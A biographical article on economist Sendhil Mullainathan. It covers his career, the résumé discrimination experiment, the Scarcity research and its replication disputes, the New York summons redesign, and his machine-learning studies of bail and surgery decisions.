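# Sendhil Mullainathan: an economist's career from behavioral economics to machine learning

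## Education, university posts and public roles

Sendhil Mullainathan is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he is a professor of both economics and electrical engineering and computer science (EECS). He became known for his work in behavioral economics, which uses findings from psychology, including people's systematic mistakes, to study economic decisions. His best-known works from that period are an experiment that used invented résumés to measure racial discrimination by employers, and *Scarcity*, a book about how having too little affects the mind. Around 2012 he turned to machine learning, in which computer programs learn from data to predict outcomes or produce content, and he has since applied it to the decisions of judges and doctors.

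Mullainathan's chair in computer science fits his background. He studied the subject as an undergraduate, once had a place to do his doctorate in it, and now uses its methods in most of his research. Before he moved to MIT in 2024, he was looking for a university at the top of both subjects, where he could have "one foot in computer science" and the other in a first-rate behavioral economics department, as he told MIT News in *The sweet taste of a new idea* (2025).

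### From mathematics to behavioral economics

Mullainathan spent his first years in a village in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and moved to Los Angeles at seven. About three years later, his father, who was not yet a US citizen, lost his job as an aerospace engineer because of new security-clearance rules. Mullainathan traces his interest in economic insecurity to that event. "I learned that the world has no bottom," he told Bob Simison for *The AI Economist* (Simison 2025), a profile in the International Monetary Fund's magazine. He also recalled hearing in high school that academics had something called tenure and could not lose their jobs, and deciding that was the job he wanted.

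At 16 he left for the Clarkson School in Potsdam, New York, an early-college program where students finish high school while taking university courses. He then went to Cornell, where he earned a BA in computer science, mathematics and economics in 1993. Mathematics came easily to him, but economics attracted him because its subject was messier. He liked its anomalies, the cases where people do something that theory rules out. One that puzzled him was that Los Angeles developers sold new houses by lottery. In standard theory, a seller with more buyers than houses raises the price until demand matches supply, so a lottery gives up revenue. A behavioral economist would ask whether buyers resent sellers who seem to gouge them, and whether sellers know this.

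After Cornell he had a place in MIT's doctoral program in computer science. He deferred it for a year to try the economics program at Harvard, and stayed until he finished his PhD in 1998. Early on, the models he was learning began to frustrate him. They described people who make wholly rational decisions with the information they have. He told the university site MIT Better World that these people "didn't resemble the people I've encountered", himself included.

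Behavioral economists took that complaint seriously, but in the early 1990s their field was a risky choice for a career. Richard Thaler, one of its pioneers and later a Nobel laureate, advised Mullainathan to study standard economics in graduate school and make a name in it first. Mullainathan recalls that this was because behavioral work was "so marginalized" that it "didn't even fit a field". Economics departments tend to hire by field (labor, finance, trade and so on), so a young economist whose work belonged to none of them had no obvious job to apply for. MIT did not add behavioral economics as a field in its graduate program until the year it finalized Mullainathan's return, according to the MIT Department of Economics' *Report to the President year ended June 30, 2024* (2024).

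He seems to have taken about half of Thaler's advice. He worked on behavioral questions from graduate school on, but he also kept a conventional specialty. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *Biography for Sendhil Mullainathan*, a short profile from his first years as a professor, lists corporate finance and macroeconomics among his teaching subjects, along with economics and psychology, and corporate governance and executive pay among his research topics. His conventional and behavioral work sometimes overlapped. In 2001 he and Marianne Bertrand, an economist at the University of Chicago and his most frequent early co-author, showed that executives' pay rises and falls partly with luck, such as a move in the price of oil. Economists had long assumed that companies design pay packages to reward chief executives for making the business more valuable.

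### MIT, Harvard and J-PAL

Mullainathan became an assistant professor of economics at MIT in 1998. His biography from those years and the MacArthur Foundation's *Sendhil Mullainathan* (2002) both give that date, though some later accounts give 1999. In his first two years at MIT, he also consulted for the Harvard Institute for International Development on a project to privatize state-owned companies in Tamil Nadu. He became an associate professor in 2002.

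In September 2002 the MacArthur Foundation made him one of that year's 24 fellows. The fellowship, which the press calls a "genius grant", was then worth $500,000 over five years, to be spent as the holder wished. He was 29. (Simison gives his age as 52 in December 2025, so he was born in 1973 or late 1972.) The foundation praised the range of his work, which by then covered executive pay, racial discrimination, how extended families in poor countries pool resources, and why poor people make so little use of checking accounts. It also singled out a theoretical paper on how memory limits rational choice. Mullainathan later sat on the foundation's board for 12 years, until June 2025.

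Mullainathan's interest in poor countries grew at MIT, where he worked with Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, both future Nobel laureates. The three founded the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab, or J-PAL, to promote randomized trials of anti-poverty programs. These trials are field experiments, which use random assignment in a real setting, such as a job market or a school system, instead of a laboratory. For example, a government might want to know whether free textbooks raise test scores. Schools that already have textbooks probably differ from schools without them in many other ways, so comparing the two proves little. If a lottery decides which schools get the books, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, and a later gap in scores larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the books. Mullainathan remains an affiliated professor at J-PAL, and J-PAL's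 *Sendhil Mullainathan* lists him as co-chair of its Partnership for AI Evidence.

Harvard spent more than a year trying to hire Mullainathan from MIT, and he accepted a tenured post in the summer of 2004. Most biographies therefore date his Harvard years from 2004, although the appointment was to begin the following spring, as Vittor reported in the student newspaper article *Harvard Snags MIT Ec Professor* (2004). Mullainathan told the paper that the two economics departments were equally good, and that he chose Harvard because it had a strong psychology department and more people working where the two fields meet. He wanted to learn more psychology and apply it to poverty and discrimination. His first assignment was to teach a graduate course in behavioral economics with David Laibson, one of his former professors.

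### ideas42 and the New York court summons

By 2008 he was trying to get this research used. That June, he and five others founded ideas42, at first a laboratory inside Harvard. Innovations for Poverty Action lists the founders as Mullainathan, Antoinette Schoar of MIT, the Princeton psychologist Eldar Shafir, Simeon Djankov of the International Finance Corporation (the World Bank's private-sector arm), Jeffrey Kling of the Brookings Institution and Michael Kremer of Harvard. On its own website, ideas42 names only Schoar, Shafir and Mullainathan in its history. Harvard and the International Finance Corporation funded the launch. Mullainathan was executive director while the laboratory was at Harvard, and it became an independent nonprofit in 2010.

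Its staff work for governments, charities and companies. When a program is failing, they look for where people behave differently than its designers expected, then change the design and test the change. Often the change is a nudge, a different way of presenting a choice, such as a new default, that steers people without removing any option. In one early job, they reviewed the US Department of Health and Human Services' programs for children and families to find where such changes might get more eligible families to enroll and stay enrolled.

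ideas42 and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab used the full method in a project on court summonses in New York City. They worked with the mayor's office, the police and the courts for three years, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Improving the Summons Process in New York City*. Mullainathan did not co-write the resulting paper. Its lead author, Alissa Fishbane, worked at ideas42, and her co-authors were university researchers.

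New York police hand out summonses for offenses such as disorderly conduct or drinking from an open container. Recipients must appear in court 60 to 90 days later, and the court issues an arrest warrant for anyone who doesn't. About 40 percent failed to appear in 2015, some 100,000 people. In *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) suspected that many had forgotten the date or never taken it in, whereas policymakers usually assume that people chose to stay away and try to deter them with penalties. Forgetting was plausible because the old form gave the most prominent space to the offense and to details such as the defendant's height and weight. The court date was near the bottom, and the only mention of a warrant was on the back. The new form had the date and place of the hearing at the top and the warning about a warrant in bold on the front.

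The researchers could not randomize the form, so they compared people who received summonses just before and just after each officer switched to the new version. Each officer carried one pad of summonses and switched when the old pad ran out or a supervisor handed over new ones, which happened at different times between March and August 2016. The last people to get an old form from a given officer should closely resemble the first to get a new one, and the two groups did have similar prior records and types of offense. In the old-form group, 47 percent missed court, above the usual 40 percent because most officers switched in early summer, when absences peak. The new form reduced the rate by 6.2 percentage points, or 13 percent.

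The second test was a true field experiment. It covered the 23,243 people, about 11 percent of defendants, who had given the officer a cell phone number. Some got no messages, and the rest got texts seven days, three days and one day before the hearing. Of those who got no texts, 37.9 percent missed court. Texts lowered that rate by 8 percentage points, or 21 percent. Messages that mentioned the warrant worked better than messages that only urged people to plan the trip, and a mixture of the two worked best, lowering the rate by 9.9 points. Fishbane and colleagues credit the two changes with 30,000 fewer arrest warrants over three years.

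That is a large effect for a redesigned form and a few text messages, though about three in ten people who received the texts still did not come to court. People who volunteered a phone number were already a little more likely to appear, so the effect on everyone else could differ. The changes may have worked by telling defendants their court dates, or by convincing defendants who already knew them that the city was serious about warrants. The results in court do not fully settle which, and the stronger effect of the texts about warrants would also fit the second explanation. To check, the researchers showed one of the two forms to each of 725 New York residents online and quizzed them after a short distraction. Of those who saw the new form, 38 percent recalled the court date, compared with 19 percent of those who saw the old one. This supports the idea that the old form failed to inform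 people, though reading a form on a screen for a survey is quite different from being handed one by a police officer.

### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Mullainathan stopped running ideas42 to take a job in government. In May 2011 he became Assistant Director for Research at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees lending and other financial services for households. Elizabeth Warren, later a senator, was still setting up the agency within the Treasury. The CFPB's announcement, *Treasury Department Announces Senior Leadership Hires for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, is undated, but a Harvard notice, HEEP's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Names Sendhil Mullainathan Assistant Director for Research* (2011), gives the date as 11 May.

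His task was to build and lead the Office of Research. Warren wanted it to give the rest of the agency analytical support and a better idea of the benefits and costs of the policies it was considering. The office's researchers could also spend a substantial part of their time on questions of their own choosing and publish the results under their own names. The CFPB promised not to review or censor this work for its policy content if it carried a disclaimer. This followed the practice of other financial regulators, including the Federal Reserve, and the agency said it hoped this would help attract good economists.

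He stayed about two years. On 13 August 2013, Consumer Finance Monitor's *And the beat goes on* repeated a Politico report that he had left, and the agency named Christopher Carroll of Johns Hopkins University as his successor. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which elected him in 2016, still lists him in the job in its entry *Sendhil Mullainathan*. *Meet the Team*, from MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work, mentions his government work "in various roles" without listing them.

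### Chicago and the return to MIT

By the end of his time at Harvard, where he held the Robert C. Waggoner chair in economics, Mullainathan was teaching courses on machine learning and big data. In 2018 he moved to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business as Roman Family University Professor of Computation and Behavioral Science, and became the first faculty director of its Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence. He won the Infosys Prize the same year, which MIT News describes as the largest monetary award for science and research in India. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's page *Sendhil Mullainathan*, he has also helped found Nightingale, an initiative in computational medicine; Dandelion, a company that promotes AI in health care; and Pique, an app meant to change how people read books.

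Mullainathan was a visitor at MIT in the academic year before he joined its faculty, and taught a course called Behavioral Algorithms. The economics department then hired him jointly with the College of Computing, and he started in July 2024. He is now the Peter de Florez Professor, with appointments in economics and in electrical engineering and computer science, and a principal investigator at the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems.

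Six months into the new post, Mullainathan gave the American Economic Association's Distinguished Lecture, titled "Economics in the Age of Algorithms". The association picks one economist a year to give the lecture at its annual meeting. Duflo, Laibson and Bertrand had all given it in the previous eight years, according to the association's *AEA Distinguished Lecture Series*.

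## Experiments on discrimination and the psychology of poverty

### The résumé experiment

Around 2000, Black Americans were twice as likely as white Americans to be unemployed, and economists disagreed about how much of this gap came from employer discrimination. Survey data could not settle the question because employers see much more about applicants than surveys record, so two workers who look alike in the data may have looked quite different to the person hiring. Some researchers had sent matched pairs of actors, one Black and one white, to interview for the same job. But no two actors are identical, and they knew the purpose of the study, which could have affected how they behaved.

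In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided both problems by inventing applicants. They adapted real résumés from job websites and sorted them into stronger and weaker ones. They chose first names that were far more common among either Black or white babies in Massachusetts birth records from the 1970s. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognize as such.

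Between July 2001 and May 2002, they answered more than 1,300 advertisements in the Sunday *Boston Globe* and *Chicago Tribune* for sales, administrative, clerical and customer-service jobs. Most employers got four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. The same résumé could therefore go to one employer as Emily Walsh's and to another as Lakisha Washington's, so differences in qualifications could not explain a gap in the results.

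Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers 4,870 résumés. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. That difference of 3.2 percentage points makes the first rate about 50 percent higher than the second, which is the source of the well-known "50 percent" figure. They estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would. The gap was as large among federal contractors and companies that advertised themselves as equal opportunity employers as it was among other employers.

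A better résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5 percent with a weaker résumé to 10.8 percent with a stronger one, while the rate for Black-sounding names rose only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent. This result depends partly on the measure of quality. When Bertrand and Mullainathan ranked résumés by a statistical prediction of callbacks instead of their own judgment, better résumés clearly helped both groups, though they still helped applicants with white-sounding names more.

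The experiment has limits, most of which the two economists pointed out themselves. They could measure only callbacks, not hiring or pay. They also tested only jobs advertised in newspapers, and many people find work through friends. The hardest problem is that a name may suggest social class as well as race. To check this, they used birth records to see how much schooling the mothers who chose each name had, and found little connection with callbacks. This makes class a less likely explanation, but employers respond to the background they imagine, which may differ from the one in the records.

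In 2022 Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters published a far larger experiment of the same kind, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's biggest companies. Black-sounding names lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points. Replies were much more common than in the earlier experiment, so the relative gap was only about 10 percent, roughly a fifth of the earlier gap. The difference between the two results is not a reliable measure of how much discrimination had fallen, because Bertrand and Mullainathan had applied to employers that advertised in two newspapers, and very large companies may hire differently.

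The later study could also measure how the gap differed between companies, because Kline, Rose and Walters applied to each one many times. Bertrand and Mullainathan had found that 8.4 percent of employers favored applicants with white-sounding names and 3.5 percent favored those with Black-sounding names, but with only four résumés per advertisement they could not tell whether a given employer was biased or the difference was due to chance. In the later study, the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies lost by applicants with Black-sounding names. Federal contractors had smaller gaps than other companies, contrary to the 2004 result.

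### The argument of *Scarcity*

Mullainathan's other main project of this period was about the psychology of poor people. In 2008 he and Shafir began writing a book about how having too little affects people's thinking, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Science of Scarcity*. One of its starting points was a wartime experiment at the University of Minnesota in which volunteers on near-starvation rations became preoccupied with food. The book, *Scarcity*, came out in 2013.

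Mullainathan and Shafir define scarcity as having less of something than one feels one needs. The definition covers busy people short of time and dieters short of food as well as people short of money. They argue that scarcity captures attention, so someone who can't pay the rent keeps thinking about it, whether they want to or not. This focus can be useful, and they cite evidence that poor people remember prices better than rich people do. But it also causes what they call tunneling, in which people neglect whatever lies outside the immediate problem.

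The preoccupation also uses up bandwidth, their word for the mental capacity available for reasoning and self-control. A parent working out how to cover this week's bills has less of it left for filling in a form or staying patient with a child.

The resulting mistakes then prolong the scarcity. A payday loan solves this week's problem, but the borrower is too focused on that problem to consider the repayment. When it comes due, the borrower has even less money and is tempted to borrow again. The authors thought busy people do the same with time, and gave Mullainathan's own habit of overcommitting as an example. "Missed deadlines are a lot like overdue bills," they wrote, in a passage quoted in *Time, scarcity, and abundance*.

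Older explanations for why poor people more often miss appointments or borrow at ruinous interest rates were based on their circumstances, such as unreliable buses, or on their education and character. Mullainathan and Shafir argued that anyone who became poor would start making some of the same mistakes. If so, the same person should think less well when short of money than at other times.

### Shoppers and sugarcane farmers

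Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013), in *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, tested this in two places. At a shopping mall in New Jersey, they asked 101 people to imagine financial problems, such as a car repair. For a random half the costs were low ($150 for the car), and for the rest they were high ($1,500). While considering what they would do, the shoppers took two tests. One was Raven's matrices, a common part of IQ tests in which people pick the shape that completes a pattern. The other measured cognitive control, the ability to override a first impulse, by having people press a key on the opposite side from a figure.

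The researchers divided the shoppers at the median income, adjusted for household size, and called the halves "rich" and "poor". The poor half corresponded roughly to the bottom quarter or third of the US population, so most were not destitute. The two groups did about equally well when the repair was cheap, but the poor did much worse when it was expensive, while the rich group's performance did not change.

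Three further experiments tested other explanations. The pattern did not appear when the same large numbers were used in problems unrelated to money, which suggested that the poor were not simply anxious about arithmetic. Paying participants 25 cents per correct answer did not remove the effect, and the poor earned 18 percent less than the rich. The effect also persisted when people finished answering the money question before taking the tests.

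Imagining a car repair is very different from living in poverty, so the team also studied 464 sugarcane farmers in Tamil Nadu, the state where Mullainathan was born. These farmers are paid once a year, at harvest. Before the harvest, 78 percent had recently pawned something and 99 percent had loans, compared with 4 and 13 percent afterwards. The sugar mills stagger the harvest over several months, so some farmers had been paid while others were still poor. This let the researchers separate the effect of money from that of the season.

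Each farmer took the tests before and after harvest. On a 10-item Raven's test, the average rose from 4.35 correct answers to 5.45. The farmers also did a version of the Stroop test, in which someone who sees "5 5 5" has to answer "three". Their average time fell from 146 seconds to 131, and they made fewer mistakes.

Hard physical work before the harvest seems unlikely to be the explanation, because 316 of the farmers had already cut their cane at the first test and were waiting for the money, and their results were much the same. The evidence on hunger is mixed. MIT News describes the farmers as sometimes close to starvation before harvest, but in a pilot study with 188 other farmers, spending on food was slightly higher before harvest than after. The pilot farmers had higher blood pressure before harvest, a sign of stress, but adjusting for this did not change the Stroop result.

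Mani and colleagues compared the effect in the mall to losing a night's sleep, or about 13 IQ points. The 13-point figure describes the immediate effect of thinking about a large bill, though people often repeat it as if it applied to poverty in general. The effect among the farmers was about three-quarters as large, which would be closer to 10 points.

### Statistical objections and the payday study

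Within months, two Dutch researchers, Wicherts and Zand Scholten (2013), objected to the statistics in *Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"*. They pointed out that splitting people at the median income discards information, because it treats someone just below the median the same as the poorest person in the sample. When they used actual incomes instead, the key finding on Raven's, that an expensive scenario lowers scores more the poorer a person is, was no longer statistically significant in any of the three main mall experiments. The cognitive-control test was designed for children, and more than half of the richer group got 11 or 12 of the 12 items right, so the test might have been too easy to show whether the expensive repair had distracted them a little.

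In *Response to Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) replied that the finding also holds across the experiments when actual incomes are used, and that the easy test does not explain the results. They pooled three experiments to get the first result, and Jason Collins, in online notes also titled *Scarcity*, thinks this raises questions about its robustness. Pooling seems defensible because the three estimates were nearly the same size and each experiment, with about 100 people, was too small to measure the effect precisely. But the mall evidence then amounts to one medium-sized experiment, whereas the original paper had presented a result and two confirmations.

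Wicherts and Zand Scholten also suspected that the farmers improved because they were taking the test a second time. To check for this, the original team had held back 100 farmers and tested them only after harvest. Those farmers did about as well on Raven's as the ones who had taken it before, so practice is unlikely to explain most of the gain. The critics found the absence of any practice effect odd, since practice usually helps people with little schooling a great deal.

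Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang posed a bigger challenge in 2016. They randomly assigned Americans with household incomes below $40,000 to take an online survey either before or after payday. In the larger of their two studies, with 2,723 people, those waiting to be paid had less money but did no worse on a Stroop test. They were more impatient about monetary rewards, but no more averse to risk. This counts against the bandwidth claim for the common shortage of money before payday.

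In 2020, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues replied in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, arguing that the comparison blurred the line between before and after payday too much to detect an effect. Nearly half of the people in the larger study had two paydays within the month, and for someone paid every two weeks, a week before one payday is also a week after the last. In their reanalysis, people surveyed within about three days before payday scored 4.8 percent lower than the group surveyed after it.

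That reanalysis is weak evidence, for reasons the authors partly concede. Participants chose which day to answer, so those who answered just before payday may have differed in other ways. The result also depends on the measure used. The reply is more convincing about uncertainty. The payday study included only people who could say when they would be paid, whereas the farmers, according to the authors, were unsure of the date and amount of their harvest income. Both results could be right if bandwidth suffers mainly when income is uncertain, though that would make the theory less general than the book suggests.

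### Tunneling and the replication record

The main evidence for tunneling came from games. In a 2012 paper, Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir gave some players a large budget of shots or guesses and others a small one. In one experiment, players with few guesses in a word game did worse on a later attention test, apparently because the game had worn them out. A large replication project led by the economist Colin Camerer failed to reproduce that result in 2018. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir then repeated all their experiments and reported in 2019 that they could not reproduce that result either, but had reproduced most of the others.

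One that succeeded was Angry Blueberries, a game in which players fire blueberries at targets. "Poor" players got 3 shots per level and "rich" players got 15. Poor players took longer to aim and scored more points per shot, which the researchers took as a sign of greater focus. When players could borrow shots at 100 percent interest, poor players borrowed heavily and ended up worse off, as if they had ignored the interest.

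tho Pesch, Langenhoff and Srinivasan (2026), in *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, accept those results but offer a simpler explanation. Early shots on each level score more because there are more targets left to hit, and the poor had only early shots. On the first three shots, which both groups could take, the poor did no better. They also faced the choice to borrow on 45 percent of levels, compared with 2 percent for the rich. When it came up, the poor borrowed 69 percent of the time and the rich every time.

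In a new version of the game, the same researchers offered both groups insurance equally often. Poor players bought about as many worthwhile policies as rich ones, and fewer bad ones. This is strong evidence against the claim that scarcity makes people overlook future costs, at least in these games. People with little money may borrow badly more often because they face the choice more often. Pesch and colleagues also note that nobody has defined what falls inside the "tunnel" of attention, so supporters can explain a good decision as focus and a bad one as neglect.

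In the broadest check, *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value* (2021), O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues repeated 20 online studies from papers that cited the 2012 paper, with samples two and a half times the original size. Only four gave a significant result, and in three of those, people made financial or consumer decisions after being reminded of tight finances. Effects on cognitive ability and well-being were minimal.

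Mullainathan, Shah, Shafir and Zhao objected in a letter titled *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). They had already found errors in the audit's analysis of two of their own studies. The auditors fixed these in *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review* (2022), but both effects remained indistinguishable from zero. The auditors also withdrew one replication that had used the wrong materials and acknowledged that two of the 20 original studies had never reported an effect. That leaves four successful replications out of 17, which is still a poor record. However, most of the studies were by other researchers, and the audit could not include studies like the one with the farmers.

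### Newer studies, and an experiment with real wages

Larger and more careful studies have since tested the idea behind the mall experiment, with mixed results. Szecsi, Bognar and Szaszi (2025), in *Do scarcity-related cues affect the sustained attentional performance of the poor*, showed 4,280 Hungarians either neutral words or words such as "unpaid bills", then tested their attention. The money words did not affect poorer people differently from richer ones. They also did not make people worry about money, so the study tested passing reminders more than real anxiety. An earlier review by two of the same researchers found 13 relevant studies, whose results varied widely and whose average effect was close to zero.

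In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to the original. They asked 479 adults in rural China to imagine an urgent expense of either 1,000 or 20,000 yuan. The large expense worried people in both provinces studied. In Yunnan it lowered scores on Raven's by about 8 percentage points, but in Shaanxi, where incomes were less than half as high, it had no effect. If financial worry always used up bandwidth, the poorer province should have shown at least as large an effect. Zhu and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis that found scarcity moderately impaired cognition, again with much variation.

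Some of the best support comes from *Do Financial Concerns Make Workers Less Productive?*, a paper on a field experiment that Mullainathan ran with Supreet Kaur, Suanna Oh and Frank Schilbach. They hired about 400 low-income workers in the Indian state of Odisha to make disposable plates out of leaves, and paid them by the piece. Some workers, chosen at random, got a large part of their earnings several days before the others. The workers paid early used the money to pay off debts and buy household essentials. Their output then rose by about 7 percent, and they made fewer careless mistakes.

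This design avoids several of the earlier problems because the workers had real money worries, relief was assigned at random, and the outcome was ordinary work instead of a puzzle. It is relevant to the bandwidth claim and to the idea that scarcity prolongs itself, since workers who are short of money also earn less. It does not test tunneling, and it measures thinking only indirectly, through speed and mistakes, so better mood or motivation could account for part of the gain. Together with the study of farmers, it suggests that serious money problems can impair people's work and thinking, even though brief reminders of money in online studies usually do not.

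### Forms and sign-up rules

In 2013 Mani and colleagues concluded that governments should avoid imposing "cognitive taxes" on poor people, such as long forms and complicated rules. They recommended helping people fill out forms, sending reminders and scheduling programs for farmers after the harvest. Wicherts and Zand Scholten thought this evidence did not yet justify timing health campaigns to the harvest. Shorter forms are easier to defend because they save people time whether or not the theory is right.

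Mullainathan told MIT News that policies are hard to change, but that the research has made people who design programs more aware of the burden they impose. He said they now realize that making aid hard to sign up for is "really going to be a massive tax" on people in financial trouble. He considers the effect on individuals more important. He recalled that when *The Guardian* covered the research, about 90 percent of the readers who commented said it matched their experience of being poor.

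## The turn to machine learning: courts and hospitals

After finishing *Scarcity*, Mullainathan "woke up on a Tuesday morning with nothing to do," he told Simison. He tries to choose subjects far from where other economists are working, because he thinks one more clever person adds little to a crowded field. In 2012 hardly anyone outside computer science was excited about artificial intelligence, so he began using machine learning to study how people make decisions.

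### Rain dances and umbrellas

Economists who study policy mostly ask about causes, such as whether smaller classes raise test scores. Machine learning does not answer such questions by itself. A program trained on hospital records may predict which patients will die without showing what would save them. But *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015) argues that many policy decisions require only the prediction. Mullainathan wrote this short paper with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, the economist Jens Ludwig and the physician Ziad Obermeyer, who became his main partners in this work.

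They explained the difference with two decisions about rain. An official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella to work only needs to know how likely rain is, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. The umbrella decision is a prediction policy problem, which means it depends on forecasting an outcome rather than estimating what causes it.

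In symbols, let X be the decision, Y the rain and π the payoff. The value of changing the decision is then

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct benefit of the decision, such as staying dry under an umbrella, and its size depends on how much it rains. The last factor, ∂Y/∂X, is the decision's effect on the rain. This effect is zero for an umbrella, so only the forecast matters, but it is all that matters for a rain dance, which has no direct benefit.

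Forecasting also calls for different statistical methods. Ordinary regression is designed to give estimates that are right on average, even if they are very noisy. Suppose it estimates the effect of one variable at 1, give or take 0.001, and the effect of another at 4, give or take 10. A forecaster would do better to shrink the 4 toward zero, although this biases the estimate. Researchers using machine learning routinely do this, and choose how much to shrink by checking which version of the model best predicts data that were not used to fit it.

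The paper's main example was hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation does little for a patient who soon dies. About 4 percent of the Medicare patients studied died between one and 12 months after surgery. An algorithm used past insurance claims to identify the riskiest 1 percent, of whom 44 percent died in that period, according to the paper's table (the text has 56 percent). Replacing the riskiest tenth of patients with healthier ones would avoid about 10,500 futile surgeries a year, but it would also delay surgery for about 38,500 people who would have lived.

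### The bail study

Bail is another decision that depends on a forecast. Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, not on guilt. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Ludwig and Mullainathan were two of its five authors, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 2018.

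Their algorithm combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. It used the current charge and the defendant's record and age, but not race. They trained it to predict failure to appear in court, because New York law, unlike that of most states, required judges to consider only that risk. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, which has caused some confusion. Simison's profile reports that the algorithm could reduce crime by 25 percent, but in the New York results that figure refers to missed court dates.

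Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 percent, and 56.3 percent of those released then missed court. These releases look like mistakes, though the judges might have known the risk and thought jail too harsh. They might also have been right about the people they jailed, for reasons missing from the data.

This last possibility creates what the authors call the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge notices that 40 seem unreliable, jails them and releases the other 60. Six of the 60, or 10 percent, miss court. A researcher with only the records would expect 10 percent of the jailed group, four people, to have missed court if released, and would conclude that releasing everyone is fairly safe. But if the judge read the defendants correctly, perhaps 20 of the 40 would have missed court. The researcher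 cannot tell from the records, because they contain an outcome (a "label" in machine learning) only for the people the judge released.

Differences between judges helped to get around the problem. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of a similar 100. Court records show which of the lenient judge's 90 missed court dates. Researchers can therefore let the algorithm jail the 10 it rates riskiest, subtract the court dates those 10 missed, and compare the remaining total with the strict judge's. Both groups then have 80 people free, and the comparison doesn't require guessing what a jailed person would have done.

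Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed 13 percentage points more defendants and had 18.7 percent fewer missed court dates. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with only 6.3 percentage points more defendants in jail. The stricter judges had picked their extra detainees from across the whole range of risk instead of jailing the next-riskiest people. The comparison would mislead if lenient judges were unusually good at spotting reliable defendants, but the researchers checked for this and found no sign of it.

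The paper's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the algorithm made every decision and so released some people whom judges had jailed. The outcomes for these people were unknown, so the researchers estimated them from the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. With the same share of defendants in jail, the algorithm reduced missed court dates by about 25 percent. Alternatively, with no more missed court dates, it cut the share in jail from 26.4 to 15.4 percent, a drop of about 42 percent.

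To test how much their results depended on the guesses, the researchers assumed the worst case, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. The gains fell sharply, to roughly 14 percent fewer missed court dates or 19 percent fewer people in jail, but they were still large for a change that needs no new jails or judges.

The algorithm also did better on outcomes it had not been trained to predict. At the same jailing rate, re-arrests fell by 11 percent and re-arrests for violent crimes by 15 percent. The share of jailed defendants who were Black or Hispanic hardly changed, and other versions of the algorithm could lower it while keeping large gains. The gains were smaller in a national dataset where "crime" meant missing court or a new arrest, with 19 percent less crime or 25 percent fewer people in jail.

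To find out why judges made mistakes, the team trained another algorithm to predict the judges' decisions. Releasing people according to this "predicted judge" gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as their mood or the defendant's demeanor, apparently made their decisions worse on the whole. Ludwig gave Simison another explanation, the gambler's fallacy. After several high-risk defendants in a row, a judge tends to release the next one, as if a low-risk case were due.

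In the original study, the algorithm outperformed each of the 25 judges with the most cases. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied a more demanding test to data from the same city. They asked whether a judge's choices could be explained by accurate forecasts, any private information, and priorities that varied with a few traits such as the defendant's age or race. The choices of at least 20 percent of the 25 busiest judges could not be explained this way. These judges treated low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. The others may also have made mistakes that the test could not detect, but this result is much more modest than the original finding that the algorithm outperformed all 25.

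The forecasts also identify only who is likely to miss court, not what would get that person there. In the New York summons project, text messages cut missed court dates by a fifth, although for much less serious offenses. A reminder might work as well as jail for some of the defendants whom an algorithm flags.

### What happened in real courtrooms

No judge used the algorithm in the bail study, and the researchers said that only a trial could show how judges would respond. New York got a new tool soon afterward. Ludwig told Simison that the researchers had built an AI tool that the city's judges use today, and *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) calls it a real-world version of the bail algorithm. The tool is connected to that algorithm but is much simpler than these descriptions suggest.

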